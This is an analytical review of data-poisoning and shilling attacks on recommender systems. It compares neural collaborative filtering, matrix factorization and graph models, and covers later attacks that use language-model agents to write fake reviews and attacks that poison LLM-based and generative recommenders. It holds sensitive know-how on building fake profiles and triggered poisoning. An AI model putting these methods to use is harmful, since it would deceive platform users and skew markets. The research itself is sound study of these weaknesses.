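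The bandwagon attack on MovieLens is also unusual because, for data with star ratings, Huang and colleagues define a popular item as one with a high average rating. This can favour a film that a few people loved over one that thousands watched. It is unclear how much this matters, since popular items made up only a tenth of the filler. On Last.fm, where they measured popularity by the number of listeners, the bandwagon attack did worse than random filler.

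### With less data or a different network

All these results assume that the attacker can copy the victim exactly. Huang and colleagues relaxed this assumption in two ways. They first hid most of the data from the attacker. The table shows the effect on random targets in MovieLens-1M, again at an attack size of 5%.

| What the attacker knows | Random | Bandwagon | MF attack | Poison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
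| All ratings | 0.0069 | 0.0080 | 0.0060 | 0.0099 |
| 30% of ratings | 0.0069 | 0.0060 | 0.0040 | 0.0092 |
| All ratings by 30% of users | 0.0069 | 0.0057 | 0.0035 | 0.0091 |

With 70% of the ratings missing, the poison model's attack reaches only about four fewer real users. Keeping part of the data secret would therefore offer little protection against it, at least when the attacker's share resembles the rest. This is partly because much of the effect doesn't depend on ratings. The random attack requires only a list of items and still achieves about two thirds of the original gain.

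In the second test, Huang and colleagues changed the number of hidden layers in the victim model and injected the profiles they had already made. On MovieLens-100K, the hit ratio for random targets rose to 0.0150, almost the same as the 0.0151 before the change, but for unpopular targets it reached only 0.0141, compared with 0.0206 before. On Last.fm, the hit ratio for random targets rose from 0.0009 to 0.0214.

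Huang and colleagues describe this last result as an increase of about 22.8 times, compared with 9.1 times when the attacker knew the structure. The multiple was larger only because the new network rarely recommended these artists before the attack. The hit ratio rose slightly less, by 0.0205 against 0.0219. At an attack size of 1% on these artists, the profiles from the poison model did slightly worse than all three simpler attacks.

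An attacker evidently does not need to know the exact number of layers, at least for larger attacks. But this is an easy test, because both networks are versions of NeuMF with the same kind of embeddings, and other families of model may respond differently. Huang and colleagues did not attack a plain MF model for comparison, so their experiments cannot show whether the hidden layers cause the vulnerability.

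### Another claim to the first attack

In September 2020, five months before the NDSS conference, *Towards Poisoning the Neural Collaborative Filtering-Based Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2020) also claimed to be first. But the 2019 work on neighbour-based systems had already tested its fake profiles on NCF, so only designing the attack for the neural model itself can count as new in the 2020 and 2021 papers.

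The recommender that Zhang and colleagues describe gives each user and item an embedding, takes the dot product, and applies a softmax function, which turns a user's scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Softmax does not change the order of the items, and the description contains no hidden layers, so this is matrix factorization with a different training loss. They may have used a fuller network in their experiments, but they do not describe one. Based on the published details, Huang and colleagues have the better claim to the first attack designed for a recommender with hidden layers, and the 2020 results are mainly further evidence that dot-product models are vulnerable.

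For their headline results, Zhang and colleagues define accuracy as agreement with the recommender's own lists from before the attack. They report that fake users equal to 5% of the real ones lower this accuracy by at least 60% on Amazon data, 17.7% on Twitter data and 58% on MovieLens. A 60% fall in lists of 30 means that 18 of the original recommendations are gone, but it does not show whether the replacements suit the user any less.

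The tests were small, with about 1,000 users in each data set and only ten test users behind each of the three headline figures. The attack needed 8% fake users to produce the same 60% fall on Amazon with 100 test users, and 10% with 1,000. For MovieLens, the detailed results give a fall of "more than 50%" instead of 58%. The effect still seems real, since a random attack of the same size changed the Amazon lists by only 0.1%.

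Zhang and colleagues also tried to promote items, which allows a closer comparison with NeuMF. When they used 50 fake accounts to promote one Amazon product, it appeared in the ten-item recommendation lists of 0.08% of the 1,000 test users, or fewer than one person on average. An average product among the 5,100 would reach about 0.2%. Promoting 30 products at once in lists of 30 worked better, though they report both 2.17% and 4.83% for what appears to be the same experiment.

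Six of the seven researchers soon attacked the real NCF. *Reverse Attack* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) includes the model of He and colleagues among its nine targets. The attacker knows neither the algorithm nor the training data, and builds a surrogate model from the recommendations a site shows ordinary visitors. On MovieLens-1M, 302 fake users displaced 39% of the items in NCF's top-10 lists.

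Huang and colleagues used the same data set and the same number of fake accounts to put a film on about 50 more lists, which is less than 0.1% of the 60,400 available places. Disrupting recommendations is much easier than steering them, because any change to a list counts as disruption, while promotion requires one particular item to outrank thousands of others. The attack may not have caused all of the 39%, since a neural model's lists also vary from one training run to the next.

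## The same fake profiles tested on different models

Huang and colleagues designed their fake profiles on a copy of NeuMF and tested them only on NeuMF. Attackers seldom know which model a service runs, so profiles designed on one model have to work on another. Researchers test this by injecting the same profiles into several models. These tests also help show whether neural recommenders are easier to manipulate than simpler ones.

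Tang and colleagues ran such a test on check-ins from Gowalla, using only users and venues with at least 15 check-ins, which left about 13,100 users and 14,000 venues. They added 131 fake users, an attack size of 1%, to promote five venues together. A real user counted as a hit if any of the five venues was in their top 50 recommendations.

### The missing part of the gradient

To improve a fake profile step by step, an attacker needs to know how each change to it would affect the attack loss. Suppose *A* is the attack loss, *F* the fake profiles and *ŵ* the model's parameters after training on them. By the chain rule,

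d*A*/d*F* = ∂*A*/∂*F* + (∂*A*/∂*ŵ*)(∂*ŵ*/∂*F*)

The term ∂*A*/∂*F* is the direct effect of the fake clicks on real users' scores with the parameters held fixed. The product that follows it is the effect the fake clicks have by changing the parameters during training.

In MF and NCF, fake clicks have no direct effect on a real user's score, because the formula for that score does not include them. They affect the score only through training.

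Tang and colleagues found that four earlier optimized attacks all left out the training term. The 2016 attack on MF, for example, treated the users' embeddings as fixed, although fake clicks change those too.

The exact calculation tracks each fake click's influence through every training step. The attacker must store the model's parameters at each step, so time and memory grow in proportion to the number of steps. An approximation that needs less of both tracks only the last few steps. Tang and colleagues compared the two on artificial data with 900 real users, 100 fake users and 300 items. The target hit ratio for lists of ten was 0.568 when they tracked all 100 steps and 0.368 when they tracked the last five. These figures are high because the attacker knew the model exactly and had one fake user for every nine real ones.

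A more exact gradient did not always produce a better attack. With ItemAE, a neural surrogate in which the fake profiles directly affect the predictions, computing the gradient through some of the training steps made the attack much stronger on the artificial data. On Gowalla, the extra computation mostly did not improve the attack against other models.

### Results on six recommenders

On Gowalla, the profiles that transferred best were optimized on WRMF, the weighted form of MF that Hu and colleagues introduced, with a gradient that included the training term. Profiles optimized on the same model with the older gradient, which left out that term, did much worse in most cases. Profiles can therefore fail to transfer because of weak optimization as well as differences between the models.

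The table shows how many percentage points the better WRMF profiles added to the hit ratio. Mult-VAE is a neural network that compresses and reconstructs a user's history. CML scores items by their distance from the user and has no hidden layers. ItemCF is a classic item-item system.

| Victim model | Most popular 5% of venues | Next 20% | Next 25% | Least popular half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (also the surrogate) | 3.91 | 2.45 | 2.17 | 1.78 |
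| ItemAE | 2.25 | 0.86 | 1.47 | 1.34 |
| NeuMF | 0.77 | 2.90 | 1.58 | 1.57 |
| Mult-VAE | 7.25 | 1.46 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| CML | 4.36 | 2.31 | 1.51 | 1.55 |
| ItemCF | 10.56 | 5.89 | 0.60 | 1.25 |

For the most popular venues, NeuMF was the hardest model to manipulate. Its hit ratio rose from 11.8% to 12.5%, a gain of about 100 users, while ItemCF gained almost 1,400. But for the other three groups of venues, NeuMF had the second-largest rise of the six models. The hit ratio of Mult-VAE, also a neural model, changed far more than NeuMF's for the most popular venues and far less for the other groups.

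NeuMF and CML are the most evenly matched models in this comparison. Both used embeddings of 256 numbers, neither was the surrogate, and before the attack their top 50 recommendations contained almost the same share of users' held-out check-ins (28.8% and 28.7%). Their rises are close for every group except the most popular venues, which suggests that NeuMF's hidden layer made little difference for those groups. The gap for the most popular venues may depend on which five venues Tang and colleagues drew, since they seem to have used only one set per group.

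They named two limits of their attack, one being that unpopular items are harder to promote. This is true of five models if the most popular group is compared with the least popular half, but not of NeuMF, where the least popular venues rose by 1.57 points and the most popular by 0.77. Even the successful cases were modest. Five average venues would together reach about 1.8% of users, and the least popular venues ended near or below that level on every model.

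The other limit is that an operator may be able to find the fake users. They chose venues about as popular as those real users chose, and they did not form a cluster in WRMF's embeddings, but they looked suspicious in Mult-VAE's. Profiles that are hard to detect with the surrogate can therefore be easier to detect with another model. Once an operator has identified a few fake users, it can also suspect their nearest neighbours.

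### Attacking the worst nearby model

Six years later, Xie, Yang and colleagues traced much of the attack's weaker effect on other models to overfitting. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (April 2026), they ran the attack of Tang and colleagues on MovieLens-1M with WRMF as the surrogate. The attack raised the target hit ratio for lists of ten by 32% on WRMF itself, but by only 16% to 22% on three other models. The fake profiles seemed to depend on details of the surrogate that the other models did not share.

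Their remedy is to design the profiles for a slightly altered surrogate, chosen to be as unfavourable to the attack as possible. The attacker first trains the surrogate on the real data and the current profiles. The program then looks for a small change *δ* to the parameters that would weaken the attack most, and improves the profiles against that altered model. In symbols, the attacker wants to

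minimise over *F* the maximum of *A*(*ŵ*(*F*) + *δ*), for ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

where *ε* limits the size of the change. For small changes the maximum is about

*A*(*ŵ*) + *ε*‖∇*A*(*ŵ*)‖

The added term is large when the attack loss rises steeply around the trained parameters. Minimising it favours profiles that still work if the parameters are slightly different. Finding *δ* takes one more gradient calculation per round, so the whole attack takes about 5% longer.

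Xie and colleagues prove an upper limit on the attack loss for any victim model whose parameters lie within *ε* of the surrogate's. This condition is unlikely to hold for most real victims. Rotating all the embeddings in an MF model leaves every dot product unchanged but can change the parameters greatly, so even two MF models may be far apart by this measure. NeuMF also has hidden layers with no counterpart in WRMF. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

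For those, they counted only five-star ratings as 1s, which left 6,014 users, 3,232 films and 226,310 interactions. They added 60 fake users to promote five randomly chosen films. The table gives the share of real users with at least one of the five in their top 20 recommendations, averaged over ten runs. BPR here is MF with pairwise training. LightGCN, SGL and SimGCL are graph models. The best attack on each victim model used the new method.

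| Victim model | No attack | Random profiles | Tang and colleagues' attack | Best attack | Additional real users, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 0.0614 | 0.0620 | 0.0743 | 0.0808 | 117 |
| BPR | 0.0294 | 0.0296 | 0.0333 | 0.0448 | 93 |
| LightGCN | 0.0417 | 0.0416 | 0.0491 | 0.0663 | 148 |
| SGL | 0.0171 | 0.0175 | 0.0196 | 0.0242 | 43 |
| SimGCL | 0.0152 | 0.0159 | 0.0203 | 0.0244 | 55 |

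Random profiles gained at most about four users. In Huang and colleagues' NeuMF experiments, random filler achieved much of the optimized attack's gain, but with 302 fake accounts instead of 60. Careful profile design may matter more when the attacker has few accounts, though the two experiments also differ in their models, data and targets.

Adding the new method to Tang and colleagues' attack helped most on models other than the surrogate. The number of additional users rose from about 78 to 102 on WRMF, from 23 to 84 on BPR, and from 45 to 135 on LightGCN. The older attack's small gains on BPR and LightGCN were therefore partly due to its fake profiles, and testing with that attack alone would have made BPR look much safer than it is.

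The choice of surrogate also mattered. When Xie and colleagues ran the older attack without the new method, switching the surrogate to LightGCN increased the attack's gain on LightGCN by about half, but reduced its gain on WRMF by about a third and on BPR by more than half. However, this evidence has flaws. SimGCL's hit ratio before the attack is 0.0152 in one experiment and 0.0242 in the other, when there were no fake profiles to explain the difference. With the new method added to the older attack, the results for WRMF and BPR are the same to four decimal places under both surrogates, which may be a copying error.

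They also confirmed that unpopular films are harder to promote. On LightGCN, the best attack gained about 340 users for targets in the most popular fifth of films, but only about 25 for targets in the rest. None of the five models attacked was NeuMF, so the results provide no direct evidence about NCF.

### Graph models use the clicks directly

Unlike MF and NCF, graph models treat the user-item matrix as a network in which each click links a user to an item. Over several rounds, LightGCN mixes each item's embedding with those of the users who clicked it, and each user's embedding with those of the items they clicked. As Wang, Liu and Shen explain in *Revisiting Item Promotion in GNN-Based Collaborative Filtering* (2023), the model then scores an item for a user by taking the dot product of their mixed embeddings. A click therefore affects the score directly as well as through training.

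Some attacks exploit this without creating any accounts. Wang and colleagues consider a seller who persuades a few real users to rate an item, for instance by sending them vouchers, and they calculate which users would help most. *On the Vulnerability of Graph Learning-based Collaborative Filtering* (2023) presents an attack that adds and removes links around one user and one item after training. On average, this attack could move an item from 10th to 2nd on that user's list. Both studies show that changes can spread through the links, but neither compares graph models with simpler ones under the same fake profiles.

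In Xie and colleagues' results on MovieLens-1M, the fake profiles gained more users on LightGCN than on either form of MF, but fewer on SGL and SimGCL. SGL and SimGCL use the same mixing step as LightGCN but add a second training task, which keeps each embedding similar when the graph or the embeddings change slightly. The order changes when the gains are measured relative to the starting values: 61% for SimGCL, 59% for LightGCN, 52% for BPR, 42% for SGL and 32% for WRMF.

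LightGCN's rounds of mixing, often called layers, are sums with fixed weights and lack the learned weights and ReLU of NCF's hidden layers. If LightGCN is easier to manipulate, its use of the links between users and items is a likelier reason than the kind of depth NeuMF has.

### NCF against plain matrix factorization

Before neural recommenders became common, comparisons were mainly between neighbour-based systems and learned models. *Assessing the Impact of a User-Item Collaborative Attack on Class of Users* (2019) cites surveys in which learned models generally resisted attacks better than neighbour-based ones, and item-item systems better than user-user ones. Those surveys mostly covered hand-made attacks. When the targets were popular, Tang and colleagues' optimized WRMF profiles changed their item-item system more than any other model, although their other profiles transferred poorly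 to that system.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems*, by Chen, Xu and colleagues, has the most direct comparison of NCF and MF under attack. They designed fake profiles for a user-user system, then injected the same profiles into NCF and into MF with pairwise training. Both models had embeddings of 20 numbers. The table gives the target hit ratios for lists of 20 before and after an attack with 2% fake users.

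| Data set | Average ratings per item | Fake accounts | MF, before and after | NCF, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon videos | 9 | 48 | 0.0033 → 0.4082 | 0.0055 → 0.3260 |
| FilmTrust | 17 | 30 | 0.0012 → 0.2565 | 0.0011 → 0.2223 |
| MovieLens-100K | 59 | 19 | 0.0052 → 0.0247 | 0.0079 → 0.0247 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that NCF is more robust. For Amazon, they compare the results as multiples of the starting value, about 123 for MF and 59 for NCF, which exaggerates the difference because NCF started higher. In absolute terms, NCF's rise was 79% of MF's on Amazon, 87% on FilmTrust and 86% on MovieLens. They also tried attack sizes of 0.5% and 1%. NCF rose less than MF in eight of the nine combinations of data set and attack size, though in one of those eight the rises were almost equal.

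With random profiles, the hit ratio rose more for NCF in four of the nine combinations, rose more for MF in four, and changed for neither in one. Some of these figures are also hard to explain. On Amazon, the hit ratio for MF fell from 0.0874 to 0.0132 when the share of fake accounts doubled from 1% to 2%. Small differences between the models may therefore be noise.

Chen and colleagues attribute NCF's robustness to its combination of MF with a multilayer network, but their test cannot separate the network's effect from the effects of other differences between the models. NCF normally trains with log loss on single cells, while their MF trains by comparing pairs of items. They do not report how accurate either model was or how many hidden layers NCF had. A poorly trained model might resist an attack because it learns less from all its data, including the fake clicks.

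The profiles also worked better on some victim models than on the user-user system they were designed for. With the same attack size, random targets on the user-user system had a hit ratio of 0.1794 on Amazon and 0.1274 on FilmTrust, both well below the figures for MF and NCF. On MovieLens, the user-user figure was 0.0911, higher than those for MF and NCF. If both tests used the same kind of targets, a mismatch between surrogate and victim does not necessarily weaken an attack.

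### Sparse data and large catalogues

The results differ much more between the three data sets than between the two models. NCF's hit ratio rose by 0.32 on Amazon, about 19 times the rise of 0.017 on MovieLens. On Amazon, 48 fake accounts put the target in front of roughly 760 more users, or 16 per account. On MovieLens, 19 fake accounts reached only about 16 more users. In the 2021 experiments on NeuMF, an attacker always needed more fake accounts than the number of users gained, but the Amazon result shows that this does not hold for all data.

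The number of real ratings per item helps to explain this. The average Amazon video has nine, so 48 fake clicks far outnumber them. If NCF draws four zeros for every recorded interaction, as in the original paper, the average video also gets about 37 zeros per pass, still fewer than the fake clicks. The average MovieLens film gets about 240 zeros and only 19 fake clicks.

Deldjoo, Di Noia and colleagues (2020), in *How Dataset Characteristics Affect the Robustness of Collaborative Recommendation Models*, studied the influence of data more systematically. They took many smaller matrices, of different sizes and densities, from each of three data sets. They ran six hand-made attacks on each sample and used regression to relate the change in hit ratio to six properties of the data. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems*, a thesis by Merra (2021), one of the group, gives the number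 of samples as 600.

- Density, the share of cells that contain a rating, reduced the effect of attacks.
- The size of the matrix also reduced it.
- The number of users per item increased it. Deldjoo and colleagues suggest that the target then has fewer competitors to overtake.
- The unevenness of ratings across items and across users (two separate properties) mattered mostly for MF.
- The spread of the rating values generally had no significant effect.

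For every combination of attack, recommender and data set, these properties together explained more than 65% of the variation in the attack's success, and more than 85% for MF on Yelp reviews. Each regression covers only one model, so the percentages do not compare the influence of the data with that of the model. Deldjoo and colleagues tested the attacks on a user-user system, an item-item system and MF, and left deep models to future work. However, the results of Chen and colleagues show the same effect of density for NCF.

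Attacks can be difficult even when the data are sparse. Xie and colleagues also attacked a set of Amazon book data in which only 0.06% of the cells are filled. They added 526 fake users to the 52,643 real ones. The average book has about 33 interactions, so the fake users far outnumber its real readers. Yet the best attacks gained only about 20 to 50 users, depending on the model.

The size of the catalogue probably explains much of this. A top-20 list holds 0.02% of the 91,599 books, compared with 0.8% of the 2,525 Amazon videos. The book data also have fewer users than items. Both properties worked against the attacker in the regressions of Deldjoo and colleagues. Many commercial catalogues are larger still, so the striking results on small, sparse data sets are a poor guide to them.

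### Whether depth is the cause

No experiment has yet shown that depth itself makes a recommender easier to manipulate. In their 2024 work on robust collaborative filtering, Zhang and colleagues describe poisoning as a continuing problem for MF, NCF and graph models. The direct comparisons suggest, if anything, that NCF is slightly harder to manipulate than MF, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that hidden layers protect against manipulation.

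NeuMF may also look safer in these comparisons than it is, because Tang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues designed their profiles on other models. A fair test would design one set of profiles on NeuMF and another on MF, then inject each set into both models. Both models would use the same loss and the same sampled zeros, and would be tuned equally carefully. The test would also need many targets and repeated training runs, since the results vary so much between targets and between runs.

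Varying the number of hidden layers from one upwards, while keeping everything else fixed, would then isolate the effect of depth.

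## Fake profiles written by language models and attacks on generative recommenders

The attacks on NeuMF and related models picked filler items by simple rules or by calculations on a surrogate model. Other attacks imitate real customers, and language models now let an attacker do this without any customer data. Some newer recommenders take titles and reviews as input, and others generate an item's code piece by piece, so results for NCF may not apply to them.

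### Copying real users' profiles

*Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presented an attack called AUSH that builds each fake profile from a real user's profile. It copies some of the user's ratings, and a neural network called the generator adds ratings for a few items the attacker picked, such as popular films in the target item's category. The target item gets the top rating. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these profiles from real ones, while the generator learns to produce profiles that the discriminator classifies as real. Together, the two networks form a generative adversarial network.

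Lin and colleagues added 50 fake profiles to each of three data sets, equal to about 5% of the users on MovieLens-100K. They attacked one shallow model, NMF, a form of MF whose embeddings contain no negative numbers, and three deep models. Two of the deep models were autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct a user's or an item's ratings. The third was neural network matrix factorization (NNMF), a 2015 model that replaces the dot product with hidden layers, as the MLP in NCF does. They left out NCF because it does not predict star ratings. The table gives target hit ratios for lists of ten on MovieLens-100K, averaged over five random targets.

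| Victim model | Random attack | Average attack | AUSH |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 0.0995 | 0.1787 | 0.1849 |
| NNMF | 0.0411 | 0.1112 | 0.1704 |
| User autoencoder | 0.0059 | 0.0231 | 0.2006 |
| Item autoencoder | 0.0918 | 0.1025 | 0.0990 |

On one data set, AUSH worked almost as well against NNMF as against NMF. On the other two, its hit ratio was higher against NNMF once and lower once, so hidden layers had no consistent effect. The benefit of imitating real users varied much more. Against the user autoencoder, AUSH reached nearly nine times as many people as the average attack, but against the item autoencoder it reached slightly fewer. On sparse Amazon data for car products, random profiles beat AUSH against NNMF.

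Most of these figures are far above the 0.0151 that Huang and colleagues measured for NeuMF on the same films with a similar attack size, probably because models of star ratings normally train only on existing ratings. They have no sampled zeros to push an obscure film's scores down, so 50 top ratings can make up nearly all the data on it. Films with at most one real rating reached about half of all users on NMF, and the random attack did as well there as AUSH.

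### Language models as fake users

AUSH needs real profiles to copy, which many services keep private. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, used a language model's general knowledge instead. Their attack, Agent4SR, uses basic facts about the target item, such as its title and category, to infer what sort of person would like it, then creates personas with an age, an occupation and interests. Each fake user looks through batches of items from the recommender, picks those that suit its persona, rates them and writes reviews. A memory of past choices keeps its behaviour consistent. These profiles tend to be harder for existing detectors to recognise than profiles generated by rules.

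Gu and colleagues tested Agent4SR with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on Amazon data about books, car products and pet supplies. They added 5% fake users and averaged the results over ten random targets. They attacked NMF, NNMF and two models that combine embeddings with review text, one early in the calculation and the other late. They compared Agent4SR with six rule-based attacks, which they ran with and without machine-written reviews against the models that use review text. Each cell below gives the target hit ratio for lists of ten under the strongest rule-based attack, then under Agent4SR.

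| Victim model | Books | Car products | Pet supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 0.1886 / 0.1891 | 0.0320 / 0.0618 | 0.1160 / 0.0934 |
| NNMF | 0.0438 / 0.0548 | 0.0142 / 0.0225 | 0.1575 / 0.1885 |
| Reviews, early | 0.0074 / 0.0112 | 0.0028 / 0.0032 | 0.0232 / 0.0269 |
| Reviews, late | 0.0057 / 0.0063 | 0.0033 / 0.0031 | 0.0205 / 0.0210 |
| Average item | 0.0028 | 0.0032 | 0.0192 |

Agent4SR beats the strongest competing attack in 10 of the 12 comparisons, though often narrowly. On NNMF with the book data, its 172 fake accounts got the target recommended to about 189 of the 3,441 users, compared with 151 for the best rule-based attack. Hit ratios are lower on NNMF than on NMF for books and car products but higher for pet supplies, so these results do not settle whether depth matters either.

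The attack had much less effect on the models that read reviews. For car products, the targets ended up about as visible as the average item. Gu and colleagues give no hit ratios from before the attack, so it is unclear whether these targets were recommended to any additional users. Their predicted ratings did, however, rise by 0.23 points on one model and 0.06 on the other.

After the attack, target hit ratios were generally higher among the least active fifth of users than among users overall. Gu and colleagues suggest that a recommender has too little data on these users to model their tastes well. NCF's sampling of zeros also suggests that less active users are easier to influence, though for a different reason.

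### What the language model contributes

To find out what the reviews add, Gu and colleagues removed them and kept the rest of the attack. On the book data, the hit ratio for the early-combination model fell from 0.0112 to 0.0072. Adding ordinary reviews raised it only to 0.0078, a gain of about two users. Reviews that mentioned features a product shared with the target accounted for the remaining gain of about 12 users. For example, a review of a game controller might call it "immersive" because the target is also an immersive gaming product. This can lead the recommender to associate the target with people who like the other product.

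On the late-combination model, the reviews barely changed the hit ratio, raising it from 0.0058 to 0.0063. Random personas did more damage, lowering it to 0.0044. These gaps amount to 2 to 14 users, so some may be noise.

NCF ignores text and star ratings, so a language model can improve an attack on it only by choosing better items. Gu, Liu and Li (2026) published an attack that uses language model agents in a conference paper, *LLM Agent-based Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested it on NCF models, under the name AgentSA, in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*. They also tested AUSH and their own attack, AGAS, in which one language model directs a group of fake users. AGAS works in rounds and adjusts the group's behaviour based on the recommendations its accounts receive. The table gives hit ratios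 for unpopular target items in lists of ten recommendations.

| Data and victim model | No attack | Bandwagon | AUSH | Agent4SR | AGAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, MF | 0.0018 | 0.0062 | 0.0106 | 0.0127 | 0.0400 |
| MovieLens-100K, NeuMF | 0.0022 | 0.0068 | 0.0100 | 0.0125 | 0.0350 |
| Amazon, MF | 0.0004 | 0.0020 | 0.0033 | 0.0056 | 0.0161 |
| Amazon, NCF | 0.0005 | 0.0022 | 0.0031 | 0.0049 | 0.0150 |
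| Netflix, MF | 0.0006 | 0.0027 | 0.0042 | 0.0063 | 0.0182 |
| Netflix, NeuMF | 0.0007 | 0.0030 | 0.0045 | 0.0065 | 0.0196 |

Agent4SR does better than AUSH in every row without access to real profiles, so general knowledge of which products appeal to the same people can apparently replace private data. Gu and colleagues likewise found their attack strongest on books, which they attribute to the amount of information about books that language models have learned. But their simulation showed popular items to the fake users more often, so part of the advantage may come from popular filler items, as in a bandwagon attack.

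The choice of language model also affects the hit ratio. Nguyen and colleagues ran Agent4SR with several models in a separate test, where hit ratios were higher overall. The hit ratio was 0.0344 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.0178 with Gemma 2 2B, a far smaller model.

MF and the neural models respond almost identically to each attack. Nguyen and colleagues describe using the same pairwise training for all the victim models, which removes one of the differences that made the earlier comparison by Chen and colleagues hard to interpret. The similar responses are some of the better evidence that hidden layers make little difference to how a model responds to manipulation, though the models may not have been equally well tuned.

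AGAS has about three times the hit ratio of Agent4SR throughout. On NeuMF with MovieLens-100K, that means about 31 additional users out of 943 for AGAS and about 10 for Agent4SR. The result suggests that attackers gain a lot from watching and adjusting, but it comes from the paper that introduced AGAS. The paper's error margins are also odd, because they are wider for NDCG than for the hit ratio, although NDCG counts the same hits with weights of at most 1.

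### Recommenders that read titles

Some newer recommenders give a language model the titles of the items in a person's history and ask it to predict the next one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, attacked such a system by rewriting the target item's title in the style of items the system often recommends, while keeping the product's identity, and by adding 2% fake users. A seller normally writes the title, so rewriting it needs no fake accounts.

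The effects were tiny. On Amazon beauty products, about 805 fake accounts raised the share of users with a target in their top ten from 0.0105% to 0.0405%, or from about 4 to 16 people out of 40,226. On book data from Goodreads, the share stayed at zero. Among older methods of altering text, tested on the beauty products without fake accounts, one that introduces typing errors raised the number to about eight people and one that swaps in synonyms lowered it to about three, but differences this small could be due to chance.

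The targets were among the least popular items in each data set, yet the beauty recommender occasionally suggested them before any attack. Zhao and colleagues explain that a model that reads text can use an obscure product's title to match it to a person. NCF learns only from clicks, so it can learn very little about such a product.

### Generating an item's code

Some large platforms now use generative recommenders that produce semantic IDs instead of titles. These are short codes that a separate program computes from the items' descriptions before training. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *AlignPoison*, studied a model with three-part codes. In their data on industrial products, the codes for two measuring tools, a digital caliper (104–186–66) and a digital angle gauge (104–196–253), begin with the same number.

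The recommender is a small language model that reads a person's history as a sequence of codes and predicts the next code one number at a time. If *H* is the history and *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ are the parts of an item's code, the item's probability is

P(*c*₁ | *H*) × P(*c*₂ | *H*, *c*₁) × P(*c*₃ | *H*, *c*₁, *c*₂)

For example, if the numbers in an item's code have probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the item's probability is their product, 0.03. The program uses beam search, which keeps only the most probable partial codes at each step, so it doesn't have to score the whole catalogue. An item with an unlikely first number is dropped, even if the rest of its code would have fitted well.

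Unlike NCF, the generative model has no separate embedding for each user or item. It represents a user by their history and an item by a code whose numbers also appear in other items' codes. The target item's code depends on its description, not on clicks, so fake clicks can only change which codes the model predicts will follow a given history.

### A target that follows a chosen item

AlignPoison is a conditional attack that promotes the target only to people who have just interacted with a particular popular item, the trigger. Someone selling a phone case might want it to appear right after people look at a certain phone. The attacker adds fake histories that end with the trigger followed by the target. Mao and colleagues also paired a target with a trigger, but their trigger need not be the last item a user clicked.

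Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can browse the catalogue and request recommendations but cannot see the model or other people's histories. The attacker still has to decide which items should come before the trigger. If a fraction *μ* of real histories end with certain items and then the trigger, and the attack succeeds in a fraction *A* of those cases, its expected contribution is

*μ* × *A*

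The attacker cannot observe either number, so AlignPoison favours items that the recommender often suggests and after which it already tends to recommend the trigger.

The experiments used Amazon data on industrial and office products, and MicroLens, a short-video dataset. Zhang and colleagues chose targets from the least popular fifth of items and paired each with a trigger from the 20 most popular. The table shows the percentage-point rise in the target's hit ratio in lists of ten, for histories that end with the trigger. The third column covers fake histories made of random items and the target, and the fourth covers the same kind of history with the trigger placed before the target.

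| Data set | Share of fake histories | Random, no trigger | Random, with trigger | AlignPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 0.5% | 0.3 | 19.9 | 36.7 |
| Industrial | 1% | 0.1 | 43.3 | 52.4 |
| Office | 0.5% | 0.0 | 15.0 | 21.5 |
| Office | 1% | 0.0 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| MicroLens | 0.5% | 0.0 | 11.3 | 23.2 |
| MicroLens | 1% | 1.3 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

In one case from the industrial data, the history contained cutting oil, an angle gauge and finally a caliper, which was the trigger. The target, a metal clamp, was not among the model's top 50 suggestions before the attack, but it ranked first with 0.5% fake histories.

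Most of AlignPoison's gain comes from placing the trigger before the target, which accounts for at least half of the gain in four of the six rows and nearly all of it in the office data at 1%. Choosing the earlier items carefully helps most when there are few fake histories, as careful filler seemed to in attacks on MF. The exact ranking of the methods is less certain, because two rival methods have identical results at all five list lengths on the industrial data at 1%, and doubling the number of fake histories sometimes made an attack weaker.

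The success rates apply only to people who have just clicked the trigger, so they can't be compared directly with the much lower rates for NeuMF. Zhang and colleagues ended each test history at the trigger, which is the best possible moment for the attacker. On MicroLens, each trigger accounts for roughly 1% of the training interactions. If about 1% of users have just watched it, a rise of 23 points among them is a rise of about 0.23 points across all users. Huang and colleagues gained about 0.8% for random films in NeuMF on MovieLens-1M, but they used fake users equal to 5% of the real ones, all promoting a single film. AlignPoison used fake users equal to 0.5% of the real ones and divided them among all its targets.

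A rough calculation shows why so few fake histories are enough. If each MicroLens training interaction counts as one history, 0.5% is about 190 fake histories, or around ten for each of 20 triggers. Each trigger has 300 to 500 real occurrences, so the target would follow it 2% to 3% of the time. Few videos are likely to follow the trigger more often, because real viewers' next choices are spread over a large catalogue. In NCF, by contrast, fake clicks on the target compete with zeros sampled from the whole population.

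### Weaknesses with and without item embeddings

In NCF, a fake click promotes the target mainly by moving the target's own embedding. AlignPoison succeeds against a model without such an embedding, so removing the embedding does not remove the vulnerability. Both kinds of recommender retrain on behaviour that anyone with an account can supply. Obscure items also remain vulnerable. The MicroLens targets had only one to five real interactions each, so hardly any real data could conflict with what the fake histories showed following the trigger.

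In NCF, an attacker needs filler items to bring a fake user's embedding close to those of real people. This is unnecessary with a generative model, which stores no user embeddings, and the attack affects real users when they click the trigger. Items also share far more of the model's weights than in NCF, where nearly all the parameters belong to individual users and items. If the model learns that one code follows another, it could therefore also promote similar items whose codes begin with the same numbers, though Zhang and colleagues did not measure this.

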